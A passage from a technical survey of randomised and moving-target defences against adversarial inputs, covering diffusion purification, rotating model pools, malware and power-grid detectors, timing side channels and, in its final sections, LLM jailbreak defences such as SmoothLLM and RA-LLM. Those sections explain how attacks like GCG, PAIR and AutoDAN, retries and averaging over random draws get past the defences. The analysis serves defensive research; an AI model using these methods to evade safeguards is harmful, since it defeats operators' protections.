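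They don't show that randomness is a strong defence either. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that DiffPure labels about 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so an attack that leaves 88% correctly labelled has achieved almost nothing. Lucas and colleagues also found that cycling through three noise patterns gave the same robustness as fresh noise. As with DRIFT's four filters, an attacker could easily compute the gradient for every pattern at each step. The changing noise probably disrupted this particular attack, and a better one would have accounted for it.

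### An attacker who knows the noise

Lucas and colleagues left open how much an attacker gains from knowing a fixed seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random noise. Two later groups tested this on diffusion purification, the type of defence that includes DiffPure. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

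| Attacker's knowledge of the noise | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Fresh noise, one draw per step | 71.9% |
| Fresh noise, averaged with EOT | 59.3% |
| Fixed noise, known to the attacker | 23.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was about 86% whether or not the noise was fixed, so fixing the noise did not itself damage the classifier. Liu and Wei regard the 23.7% as genuine robustness and the rest as a result of the attacker's poor gradients. To explain why EOT is weak, they compare the alterations it finds with the best alteration for a particular draw. The similarity averaged only 0.17, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. EOT finds an alteration that works fairly well across many draws, but the service uses only one draw.

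In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence on randomness but propose strengthening it by making the gradients vary more between draws. Their view seems more useful for judging a single submission, because an attacker facing fresh noise doesn't know the next draw. The extra protection is therefore real, even if better attacks may reduce it.

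Experiments by Liu and colleagues also suggest that the 67% for DiffPure with fixed noise may be too high. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as the defence's only random part, but many diffusion purifiers also add noise at each cleaning step. Liu and colleagues tested one such purifier, which kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise but lost most of it when the attacker also knew the later noise. If Lucas and colleagues fixed only the starting noise, their "deterministic" version was still partly random.

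When Liu and Wei prepared alterations against one fixed seed and tested them on another, robust accuracy was 77.4%. For a single submission, fixed noise that the attacker doesn't know can therefore protect about as well as fresh noise. The attacker in this test couldn't average over seeds or learn from the target's answers, and either would probably lower robust accuracy.

Averaging over fresh noise takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues ran an attack of 200 steps, with 20 samples per step, on 1,024 photographs. This took about seven days on eight graphics cards, or 1.3 card-hours per image. The attack reduced robust accuracy to 35.3%, compared with 46.9% for a shorter attack. An attacker could easily run it on one important image, and resubmitting the finished image takes almost no extra computation.

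### Retesting diffusion purification with repeated draws

Most early evaluations of diffusion purification purified each finished adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that this underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image, and proposed testing each image over several random purification runs.

Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in earlier gradient calculations and tested DiffPure under several definitions of a successful attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier kept 48.1% robust accuracy when each finished image was tested with one draw, and 30.9% when a single error in 20 draws counted as success. The two attacks also differed in other settings, so the comparison is rough. But if every image had the same 48% chance of a correct label on each draw, almost none would be labelled correctly in all 20. Some images are evidently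 much harder to attack than others, and retrying helps mainly with images that the classifier gets right on some draws and wrong on others.

On a larger classifier, they tested ten draws at every step of an attack lasting up to 100 steps, and stopped as soon as the classifier was wrong on one draw. Robust accuracy fell to 17.2%. This is a severe test, since the attacker gets up to 1,000 draws while preparing one image. It also counts an error on the attacker's own machine as a success, although the real service will draw again when the image is submitted. If only one draw in ten misleads the classifier, the attacker still needs ten submissions on average.

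When the same classifier took a majority vote over ten cleaned copies, it kept 39.5% accuracy under attack. The vote also raised accuracy on unaltered images slightly, from 89.1% to 91.0%.

A vote protects much less against an alteration that works on most draws. Kassis and colleagues designed one that changes neighbouring pixels together, so the added noise is less likely to hide it. They limited how different the image could look instead of how much each pixel could change. Robust accuracy fell to 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies per vote, and to zero on ImageNet with eight copies. *TARO* (2026) reports that the same kind of attack reduced the robust accuracy of another version of DiffPure to zero, while a newer purifier held up better.

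Voting is also slow when each copy goes through a diffusion model. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) timed this purification on photographs containing text that an AI agent had to read. Cleaning one copy took 63.7 seconds with a 200-step purifier and 1.4 seconds with a four-step version. Cleaning 20 copies one after another for a vote would take 21 minutes with the first and 28 seconds with the second.

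The four-step purifier lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10.8 percentage points when Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of individual draws, and by 4.0 points when they took a vote of 20. A service may therefore need votes just to give honest users acceptable answers. Using fewer cleaning steps can reduce the computation these votes require. In *ADBM* (2024), reducing one purifier from 100 steps to 10 lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.2% to 41.0%.

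### Retry limits, cached answers and secret seeds

The simplest remedy is to limit retries, which works best when each attempt rarely succeeds. If a well-prepared image fools the classifier half the time, it will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues accept that a login system can block someone after about ten failures, but point out that filters for spam and phishing often have no such limit.

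A service can instead store its first answer to each image and return it whenever the image is resubmitted. Deriving the seed from the image has the same effect without storage. Researchers have proposed giving repeated queries the same answer to protect models against copying, where the attacker repeats queries to average out noise in the answers. *ADAGE* (2025) reports that up to about 200 repetitions gave such an attacker little benefit in tests, but still suggests giving repeated queries the same noise as a further precaution.

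*ADS-C* (2026) changes each answer in a way that depends only on the input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. But an input that gets a wrong answer gets it every time, so an honest user can't fix the error by trying again, and an attacker who finds such an input can use it indefinitely.

An attacker can get around these remedies by changing the image very slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing any one of them by a single level produces a new image that looks the same. If the seed depends on the exact pixels, each variant gets a new draw, so the attacker can keep retrying. A seed derived from a coarse thumbnail would stay the same under the smallest changes, but somewhat larger ones could still alter it.

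The seed also has to depend on a secret key. Otherwise, a white-box attacker could try variants on private hardware until one got a favourable draw. If each variant had a 1% chance, this would take about 100 tries on average. The attacker would then need only one submission to the real service, so a retry limit wouldn't stop the attack.

Using one secret seed for all images would prevent attackers from exploiting tiny changes, since two nearly identical images with the same noise will almost always get the same label. But it would also remove the randomness that Lucas and colleagues acknowledge helps against black-box attacks, which search by querying. A defender therefore has to decide whether repeated retrying or a guided search is the greater danger.

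Lucas and colleagues also favour fixed noise because it makes a defence easier to test. Evaluators can check every point on a grid of nearby images, at least within a small slice of the possible alterations, to see whether a gradient attack has missed any errors. On one defence that used no randomness, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. With fresh noise, evaluators would have to test each point many times. A defender could fix the noise during testing and use fresh noise in service, but the results would apply only to the fixed version.

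None of these measures does much to stop an attacker who has many different inputs to try. If each of 100 unrelated images has an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, whether the noise is fixed or fresh. Fixed noise helps most when the attacker needs one particular file to get through, and it does little to hinder a spammer who can easily rewrite a message.

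## Rotating among models or system settings

A defender can switch among a pool of models, or rotate a whole service among different software or physical settings, instead of adding noise to each input. An attacker can defeat the rotation by finding an attack that works on most of the pool, or by learning which member is active and attacking that one.

Pools of models are usually small. Ten models give only 3.3 bits of entropy, so the protection depends mostly on how differently the models behave. If the defender picks one model at random for each query, each query still needs only one inference call, but the defender has to train and store every model. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents this random choice as an alternative that uses less computation than running all the models and combining their answers.

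### When a choice between two models helps

Suppose a defender tosses a coin to choose between two image classifiers. The table gives the chance of a correct label under the best possible attack on an image that both classifiers label correctly when it is unaltered.

| Alterations available to the attacker | One fixed model (average of the two) | Random choice, one attempt | Random choice, unlimited attempts |
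|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None that fools either model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Some that fool one particular model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Some for each model, but none that fools both | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| One that fools both models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing a model at random helps only with images in the third row, and only if the attacker cannot retry. With unlimited retries, it does worse than a fixed model on images in the second row, because it will eventually select the vulnerable model.

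Images in the third row can also mislead evaluators. If the two models' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel out, an EOT attack doesn't change the image, even though following either gradient alone would succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the usual adaptive version of projected gradient descent gives a false sense of security for this kind of defence. Their own attack succeeded in cases where that method failed, and across several architectures and datasets they found randomly chosen models more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained one. The models in those pools were presumably weaker individually, because on a single attempt a random choice can't do worse than the average member.

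The same problem may have weakened the averaging attacks on DRIFT's four filters.

### How Morphence-2.0 builds its pool

Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, build a pool of ten image classifiers from one trained base model:

1. Copy the base model ten times and add random noise to each copy's parameters.
2. Retrain each copy on its own transformed version of the training images, for example shifted or rotated ones. If its accuracy stays too far below the base model's, start again with less noise.
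3. Train some of the copies further on adversarial examples. Amich and colleagues did this for five of the ten models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for nine of the ten on CIFAR-10.

A detector measures how far each input lies from the training data, since adversarial examples tend to lie further away than ordinary images. Inputs beyond a threshold go to the adversarially trained models, and the rest go to the others. Within each group, the defence returns the most confident model's prediction. Only the pool of models is drawn at random, so the same image gets the same answer until the defender replaces the pool.

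On CIFAR-10, this design leaves only one ordinary model, which handled 92% of unaltered images at the higher of two detector thresholds. Most honest users therefore get their answers from one fixed model between replacements. If the service runs only the group that the detector selects, an honest query takes about 1.6 inference calls on average, plus the detector. If the service runs all ten models on every query before picking an answer, an honest query takes ten calls.

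The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. The higher threshold treats fewer inputs as suspicious.

| Attack | Base model | Adversarially trained model | Morphence-2.0, higher threshold | Morphence-2.0, lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.6% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 79.4% |
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 20.0% | 36.6% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 10.1% | 14.5% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
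| C&W (seeks the smallest alteration) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| SPSA (uses queries only) | 39.0% | 59.1% | 70.1% | 75.1% |

On MNIST, the defence kept at least 86% accuracy under all four attacks and lost almost nothing on unaltered digits.

These results probably overstate the defence's robustness. The first three attacks had white-box access to the base model but not to the pool, so their results show how well attacks on the base model transfer to the pool. An adaptive attacker could use the published method to build similar pools privately, then look for an alteration that fools most of their members without triggering the detector. SPSA queried the defence itself, but it seems to have been a weak attack. It left the undefended model 39% accurate, even though it could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range, almost ten times the common limit of 8/255.

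### Why attacks transfer within a pool

An attack transfers when an input that fools one model also fools another. Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories, and so share weaknesses. Morphence's models are especially alike because they all start from the same base model.

Amich and colleagues measured how often adversarial images transferred between four models that had no adversarial training. When they retrained all four on the same CIFAR-10 images, an FGSM image that fooled one model fooled another 95% of the time. Retraining each model on its own transformed images reduced this to 86%. For SPSA, the rate fell from 84% to 78%. On MNIST, the SPSA rate fell from 52% to 40%.

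Adversarial training reduced transfer when only some of the four models received it. Transfer increased again when all four were trained this way, because the models became more alike. Adding more noise to the parameters also generally reduced transfer, but it lowered accuracy on MNIST.

Transfer limits the benefit of a bigger pool. Suppose an input fools one of $n$ models and has probability $t$ of fooling each of the others. If the defender picks a model at random, the input succeeds with probability

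$$\frac{1+(n-1)t}{n}.$$

With $t=0.86$, this is 87% for ten models and still 86% for a thousand. With $t=0.20$, it would be 28% for ten models. Once a pool has a few models, making them less alike helps far more than adding more of the same kind.

### Replacing the pool after a fixed number of queries

Given enough queries, an attacker could work out which model answers which inputs. Morphence-2.0 therefore discards its whole pool of models after $Q_{max}$ queries and activates another prepared in advance. Amich and colleagues set $Q_{max}$ to 1,000.

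They used SPSA to find adversarial images for the first pool, then tried the successful ones on the next four pools. On MNIST, 87% of them stopped working, but on CIFAR-10 only 21% did. An attacker reusing these images would therefore need about 7.7 attempts per success on MNIST and only 1.3 on CIFAR-10. The new CIFAR-10 pools evidently shared most of the first pool's weaknesses.

Replacing the pool may do more against a search that is still under way. Redrawing a memory layout at most doubles the work of an attacker who must guess it all at once, but it can add far more work for one who learns it piece by piece. A query attack on a classifier resembles the second case because it builds on earlier answers. A smaller $Q_{max}$ allows fewer queries before the pool is replaced. All users' queries count towards this limit, so an attacker who sends a tenth of the traffic gets only about 100 queries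 per pool when $Q_{max}$ is 1,000.

However, a smaller $Q_{max}$ requires more retraining. Let $T_n$ be the time needed to build a pool, $T_q$ the time per query and $K_t$ the number of pools in reserve. To avoid running out before the next pool is ready, the defender needs

$$K_t\,Q_{max}\,T_q > T_n,$$

and Amich and colleagues therefore set the best $Q_{max}$ at $T_n/(K_tT_q)$, rounded up.

A continuously busy service uses up a pool every $Q_{max}T_q$ seconds. If the time to build one, $T_n$, is longer than that, a reserve helps only until it runs out. The defender must then raise $Q_{max}$ to $T_n/T_q$, unless several pools are built at once. The experiment used five pools and 5,000 test queries, so it did not test whether training could keep up. Five pools would last only 50 seconds at 10 milliseconds per query.

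In this invented example, a pool takes one hour to train on a graphics card and each query takes 10 milliseconds on the same card. The last column assumes the attacker sends all the traffic.

| $Q_{max}$ | Training time per query | Overhead ratio, counting training | 100-query attacks that fit before replacement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 36 seconds | 3,601 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 361 | 10 |
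| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | 37 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.036 seconds | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0036 seconds | 1.4 | 10,000 |

With these numbers, replacing pools often enough to interrupt a 100-query attack would require too much training. Replacing them after a set number of queries also lets the attacker force the defender to train more, since 1,000 queries that take ten seconds to answer trigger an hour of training.

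### Malware detectors that hardly moved

Attacks of about 100 queries are realistic against some classifiers. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four moving-target defences on programs described by lists of features, such as the permissions each program requests.

| Defence | Models in the test | How it was meant to move |
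|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | 20 altered copies of one neural network, which vote | Builds new copies when idle |
| Morphence (the version before 2.0) | 4, of which 3 adversarially trained | Replaces the models after 1,000 queries |
| MTDeep | 5 neural networks | Chooses a model by game theory |
| StratDef | Models of several types | Chooses a model strategically for each query |

The attackers tried to make malware look harmless without removing its malicious functions. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's verdicts, while the gray-box attacker also had the detector's training data. Neither knew that the target was a moving-target defence, so neither was fully adaptive, although Rashid and Such designed one attack to account for that possibility.

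That attack relies on transfer. The attacker trains four substitute models of different types, alters a program to fool one of them, and submits the altered program only if it fools at least three of the four. This worked better than using a single neural network as the substitute. In the query attack, the attacker adds features from harmless programs one at a time until the verdict changes, using at most 500 queries. The black-box version can also remove features where the data allow it.

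| Data | Transfer attack, black-box (highest rate) | Query attack, black-box (average) | Query attack, gray-box (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% | 84.6% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% | 79.6% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The table gives evasion rates, and the averages include three defences that don't move. The transfer rates are shares of the programs that had already fooled the attacker's own models, not of all the malware tested. Rashid and Such altered the feature lists rather than building working malware, which might be harder.

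Attacks on most defences needed fewer than 100 black-box queries on the Android data and fewer than 150 on the Windows data. An attacker could therefore complete at least six such attacks before Morphence reached its limit of 1,000 queries. StratDef did better in some tests, and the black-box query attack on DREBIN had an evasion rate of only about 20% against it.

Two of the defences varied very little. MTDeep's calculation always selected a single model, so the other four added nothing. DeepMTD did not seem to build new copies effectively. For every defence except StratDef, a program that evaded detection once did so again on all 100 resubmissions. Against StratDef, programs from the black-box transfer attack evaded detection 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. Even at 53%, an attacker who can resubmit needs about two attempts on average.

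Rashid and Such also worked out Morphence's replacement limit by sending one input 10,000 times. The verdict changed after roughly 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000 queries, which suggested that the models changed at least every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can start a search just after a replacement.

Rashid and Such recommend that defences move independently of users' activity, which would also stop attackers from triggering retraining, and that they mix different types of model. A later version of the paper adds that the number of models did not correlate strongly with robustness. DeepMTD had five times as many models as Morphence but was easier to evade. Rashid and Such also advise defenders to check that a defence actually moves in operation.

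### Changing the settings of a power grid

Replacing models mainly takes computing time, but changing a physical system can add to its running costs. Power-grid operators check whether meter readings fit a mathematical model of the grid. An attacker who knows the model can falsify readings so that they still fit. Operators can make the attacker's model out of date by using devices on some transmission lines to adjust the lines' reactance, a property that affects how power flows.

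*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* compares a method that calculates the single best adjustment for each situation with a diffusion model that generates several good ones. The table gives results for simulated grids with 118 and 300 connection points.

| | Calculated, 118 | Generated, 118 | Calculated, 300 | Generated, 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
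| Added generating cost per hour | $5,300 | $1,700 | $18,600 | $5,400 |
| False readings detected | 95.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
| Computing time per adjustment | 19.5 s | 0.59 s | 96.4 s | 1.43 s |

The operator pays the added generating cost whether or not anyone attacks. On the smaller grid, a year of continuous use would add about $46 million with the calculated adjustments and $15 million with the generated ones. This cost depends on how far the adjustments move the grid from its cheapest operation, not on how often they change, though frequent switching also wears out the devices. Earlier research suggests that hourly changes may be frequent enough because attackers need time to learn the new settings.

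The detection rates in the table apply to attackers who still use the grid model from before the adjustment. In a separate test, attackers trained a neural network on past readings and used it to produce false ones. As they gathered more readings, detection fell fastest with the calculated method, because it chooses nearly the same adjustment whenever demand is similar, which keeps old readings useful.

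Detection held up best when the defender chose at random from the five generated adjustments, even though always using the highest-rated one would give a better balance of detection and overhead against an attacker who isn't learning. The test did not cover attackers who recognise recurring settings and learn each one separately. Such an attacker might do considerably better, since each situation has only five candidates.

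A defender can also combine physical changes to power lines with a pool of models. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, considered attackers who also try to fool a neural network that checks the readings. A pool of networks detected up to 94.2% of these attacks, and adding moderate changes to the lines raised this above 99%. Updating the networks took much less computing with the combination than with the pool alone. Changing the lines alone could also work, but needed larger and more expensive adjustments.

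### Identifying the active configuration from response times

An attacker may be able to identify the active member of a pool without attacking it. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, studied cloud services that rotate among different software while an attacker times their responses. Let $U(c)$ be the average response time of configuration $c$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest difference the attacker can reliably detect. A set of configurations is ε-close, meaning that the attacker cannot tell its members apart, if its slowest member $s$ and its fastest member $f$ satisfy

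$$U(s)-U(f)\le\varepsilon.$$

The largest ε-close set shows how many members of the pool really add uncertainty.

The first experiment rotated among four versions of Python on Amazon's cloud. Versions 3.9, 3.10 and 3.12 averaged between 2.14 and 2.20 milliseconds per response, but version 3.11 averaged 2.52. An attacker who can detect differences smaller than about 0.35 milliseconds can therefore tell when version 3.11 is running, leaving only three versions that look alike.

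Individual response times had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 milliseconds, so the attacker has to average many of them. About 200 responses would be enough to distinguish version 3.11 from the others with roughly 97% accuracy. If the small differences among the other three are real, distinguishing the fastest from the slowest with the same accuracy would take about 8,000 responses.

Rotation limits how many responses the attacker can collect. If each configuration runs for time $\Delta$ and the attacker sends $r$ probes per unit of time, the smallest detectable difference is roughly

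$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r\Delta}}.$$

At ten probes a second, 200 responses take 20 seconds and 8,000 take over 13 minutes. A defender who rotates every minute would hide the differences among the three similar versions but would not hide version 3.11. The defender has to rotate four times as often to double the smallest difference the attacker can detect.

The second experiment combined three web servers, three Python versions and three databases, giving 27 configurations.

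| Smallest difference the attacker can detect | Configurations that look alike | Entropy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 ms | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| 1.9 ms | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| 12.5 ms | 27 | 4.8 bits |

Response times differed by up to 13.8 milliseconds between databases and up to 3.2 milliseconds between web servers, so an attacker with precise timing could identify both. The Python version had no measurable effect, because each request spent about 8 milliseconds waiting for the database whichever version was running. With timing precise to 0.1 milliseconds, the attacker remained uncertain only about the Python version, even though one of the same versions had stood out in the first experiment.

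The counts in the table seem slightly too high, because Sengupta and Chowdhary counted configurations within $\varepsilon$ on either side of a target time, while their definition limits the whole spread to $\varepsilon$. The full pool spans 17.0 milliseconds, so by the definition all 27 configurations would look alike only to an attacker who could not detect a difference that large.

Random delays protect only temporarily, since the attacker can average them out. A defender could instead add a fixed delay to the faster configurations. In the first experiment, this would make three of the Python versions about 16% slower. In the second, the fastest database would need an extra 13.8 milliseconds per request to match the slowest.

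Equal response times may not be enough if the attacker can also observe something else, such as processor or memory use. In a simulation with 1.3 million configurations, 87% looked alike on one measure but only 13% did on two measures together. The defender's own measurements also have to be accurate. When Sengupta and Chowdhary added small errors to the simulated times, every pool they selected had a wider true spread than intended. A defender should therefore aim for a smaller spread than the attacker could detect.

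## Randomised prompts and outputs in language models

The operator of a language model can randomise the user's request, the instructions around it, how the model picks its words, or which model answers.

These defences address two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page it has to summarise. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain that prompt injection works because the model receives the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only the text itself indicates which parts are instructions.

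As with images, an adaptive attacker can look for an input that works under most random draws, or retry. Retrying often works even without a randomised defence, because most services already choose each word partly at random.

Bayoumi and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed within ten attempts against non-random defences. One such defence wraps the user's message in fixed markers and tells the model to treat the text between them as data. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a single standard prompt per harmful request succeeded 20.3% of the time against this defence. When a second language model could write up to ten prompts per request, the success rate rose to 56.7%. Without a defence, it rose from 34.0% to 74.3%.

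Most of the increase came from the extra attempts rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to the undefended model, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 70, and one that saw them succeeded on 72. The requests also differed greatly in difficulty. If each attempt had an independent 20.3% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded on about 90% of the requests, but the actual figure was 57%.

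### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing from images to text:

1. Make $N$ copies of the request and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Check each answer for signs of a successful jailbreak. In the simplest version, any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as one.
4. If more than half of the answers count as jailbroken, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

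An ordinary request still gets an answer under the simplest check, because the model answers most of the copies and the defence returns one of those answers.

SmoothLLM mainly targeted GCG, a white-box attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request and uses gradients to improve the string. Small changes to the string easily break the attack. In the original tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, both small open models from 2023. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and randomly replaced characters in each copy.

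The defence was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises attacks in ordinary language, because an ordinary sentence remains readable after a few typing errors. With ten copies, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the reason for the weaker effect still applies.

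SmoothLLM makes one full inference call for each of its $N$ copies of the prompt, so its overhead ratio in calls is $N$, typically between 2 and 20. The delay can grow much less than the number of calls. Going from two copies to ten on Vicuna raised the time per request only from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds, presumably because the GPU processed the copies in parallel.

The altered text also makes answers less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing between the two choices would score 50%, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, it scored 70.3% if the changes were in one continuous block and 64.3% if they were scattered.

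Robey and colleagues report that a variant of the defence avoided the loss on a separate instruction-following test by returning the answer to the unaltered request. As published, however, the rule would return that answer even when the altered copies had exposed an attack. The description probably contains an error, because the variant's reported attack success rates are low.

### How the vote changes an attack

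The table gives the chance that an attack wins the vote, assuming it works on each altered copy with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance per copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 0.015% | 0.00007% |
| 30% | 9% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| 70% | 49% | 85% | 95% |

As with image classifiers, adding copies stops fragile attacks but helps an attack that works on most copies. If an attack has a 30% chance of fooling each copy, the attacker would need about 21 submissions on average to get past a vote of ten copies, which is feasible if the service allows retries.

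Robey and colleagues also calculate a guarantee, assuming that an attack string stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. In their tests on Llama 2, the average request, including the attack string, was 168 characters long, so changing 5% of it alters eight characters. A string that still works after any eight changes would always get past the defence. The guarantee therefore applies to the strings that existing attacks produced, and an adaptive attacker would try to find ones that tolerate more changes.

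The SmoothLLM paper tests an attack designed around its defence. The defence has no usable gradient, so the attack optimises strings against an approximation that alters tokens instead of characters. When tried on the real defence with ten copies of each prompt, these strings worked no better than ordinary ones. The standard GCG run in the paper's experiments takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 queries per string. That budget is large, but one failed approximation is weak evidence of robustness, as the image defences broken in 2018 showed.

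Robey and colleagues compare GCG's 256,000 queries with the defender's 20 or fewer and call the defence five to six orders of magnitude more efficient than the attack. But 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, only about four orders of magnitude. The ratio also does not measure how much the defence increases the attacker's effort, because GCG uses the same 256,000 queries when there is no defence. An attacker can also reuse a successful string, while the defender makes extra calls for every request.

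*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a smoothing defence that works with any model, including those available only as a hosted service, and reports that it is effective against established and adaptive attacks.

### RA-LLM

In RA-LLM, random changes to the request determine whether the user gets an answer but don't affect its content. The defence, described in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), first runs the model on the original request. If the model doesn't refuse, the defence makes up to 20 copies of the request, each missing a random 30% of the tokens, and generates only the first ten tokens of each reply. If four of these replies begin with a refusal, the defence rejects the request. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

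The defence stops as soon as the outcome is certain. An attack may produce four refusals within a few copies, but a harmless request needs at least 17 copies, since until then four refusals are still possible. On two small models, the checks added 12% to 19% to the response time for attacks, and 42% to 44% when the defence ran all 20 copies. An honest user therefore faces an overhead ratio of about 1.4 in time and 18 to 21 in calls, although nearly all of those calls are very short.

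The overhead is larger when measured in money. Running all 20 copies added 1.25 to 1.50 times the normal cost at the prices Cao and colleagues used for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for an overhead ratio of 2.25 to 2.50. These figures assume requests of about 23 tokens. The 20 copies together contain 14 times as much text as the original, so long inputs are much more expensive to check. For a 5,000-token document with a reply as long as those in their tests, the GPT-4 ratio would be nearly 14.

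In the 2023 results, the defence cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98.7% to 10.7%, and that of handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 from 82% to 8%. It did worse against AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from a handwritten one and whose success rate on Vicuna fell from 90.7% to 42.0%. The share of harmless questions answered fell by 0.6 percentage points on Vicuna and 3.3 on Guanaco, another small model, and did not change on GPT-3.5.

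Cao and colleagues prove that the defence will reject an attack under certain conditions, but at their default settings this guarantee can apply only to attacks that add a single token. The proof requires the model to refuse shortened copies of the plain harmful question with a probability above $t+c$. Here $t=0.2$ is the threshold for rejection, and $c$ is the chance that at least one of the attacker's added tokens survives the random deletion. A single added token survives 70% of the time, so the model would have to refuse more than 90% of the copies. With two added tokens, $c$ is at least 0.91 and the required probability exceeds 1.

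### Failed searches against RA-LLM

Cao and colleagues tested three attacks designed to evade RA-LLM but did not report a query budget for any of them. The first attack repeated the adversarial text up to five times so that some of it would survive deletion. The repetition lowered the attack's success rate both with and without the defence.

The second ran AutoDAN and TAP, an attack that uses another language model to refine its prompts, directly against the defended model. Neither found a working prompt. However, when the same attacks had prepared their prompts on undefended Vicuna, 42% of AutoDAN's prompts and 16% of TAP's got past the defence. An attacker who knew about RA-LLM could have started from those. The direct searches probably failed because the defended model gave every rejected prompt the same refusal, which didn't show which prompts were closer to working.

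The third applied EOT to GCG by deleting a random 30% of the tokens before optimising the rest. The loss kept fluctuating near its starting value. The attack seems to have used one random deletion at a time, without averaging over several. GCG also keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, and with only one deletion, that loss may have been low by chance.

Cao and colleagues note that attacking all 20 copies at once would take about 20 times as much computation per step. Robey and colleagues put an ordinary GCG run at about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so the larger attack might take 30 hours. Many attackers could spend that long on an important target, particularly if the result worked more than once.

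### Twenty search iterations against both defences

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and RA-LLM with AutoDAN-Turbo, a black-box attack that collects useful strategies as it searches. The attack had up to 20 search iterations per harmful request and could learn from the defended model's replies. It was only partly adaptive because it was not designed around either defence.

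To calculate the search effort per success, we need to know whether the reported average number of iterations includes failed searches. On undefended Vicuna, 61.6% of searches failed. If each failure had counted as the full 20 iterations, the failures alone would have brought the average to 12.3, but the reported average is 7.5. Either the failed searches counted as fewer iterations, or the average covers only successful ones. The table gives the results for Vicuna under both readings. For the second, we assume that each failed search used all 20 iterations.

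| | No defence | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success rate | 38.4% | 22.8% | 5.6% |
| Reported average iterations | 7.50 | 10.50 | 15.75 |
| Iterations per success, if the average covers all searches | 19.5 | 46.1 | 281 |
| Attack-cost ratio | 1 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Iterations per success, if it covers successes only | 39.6 | 78.2 | 353 |
| Attack-cost ratio | 1 | 2.0 | 8.9 |

The RA-LLM figures depend on about 18 successes in 320 searches, so the true success rate could easily be between 4% and 9%. RA-LLM also did better on Vicuna than on the other three models tested. On those three, its attack-cost ratio was between 3.1 and 4.8 across both readings, and SmoothLLM's was between 1.2 and 3.2.

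Li and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with only one altered copy per request, so the overhead ratio in inference calls was 1. On Vicuna, the defence roughly doubled the attacker's search effort. With a single copy there was no vote, and the results don't show how ten copies would have performed.

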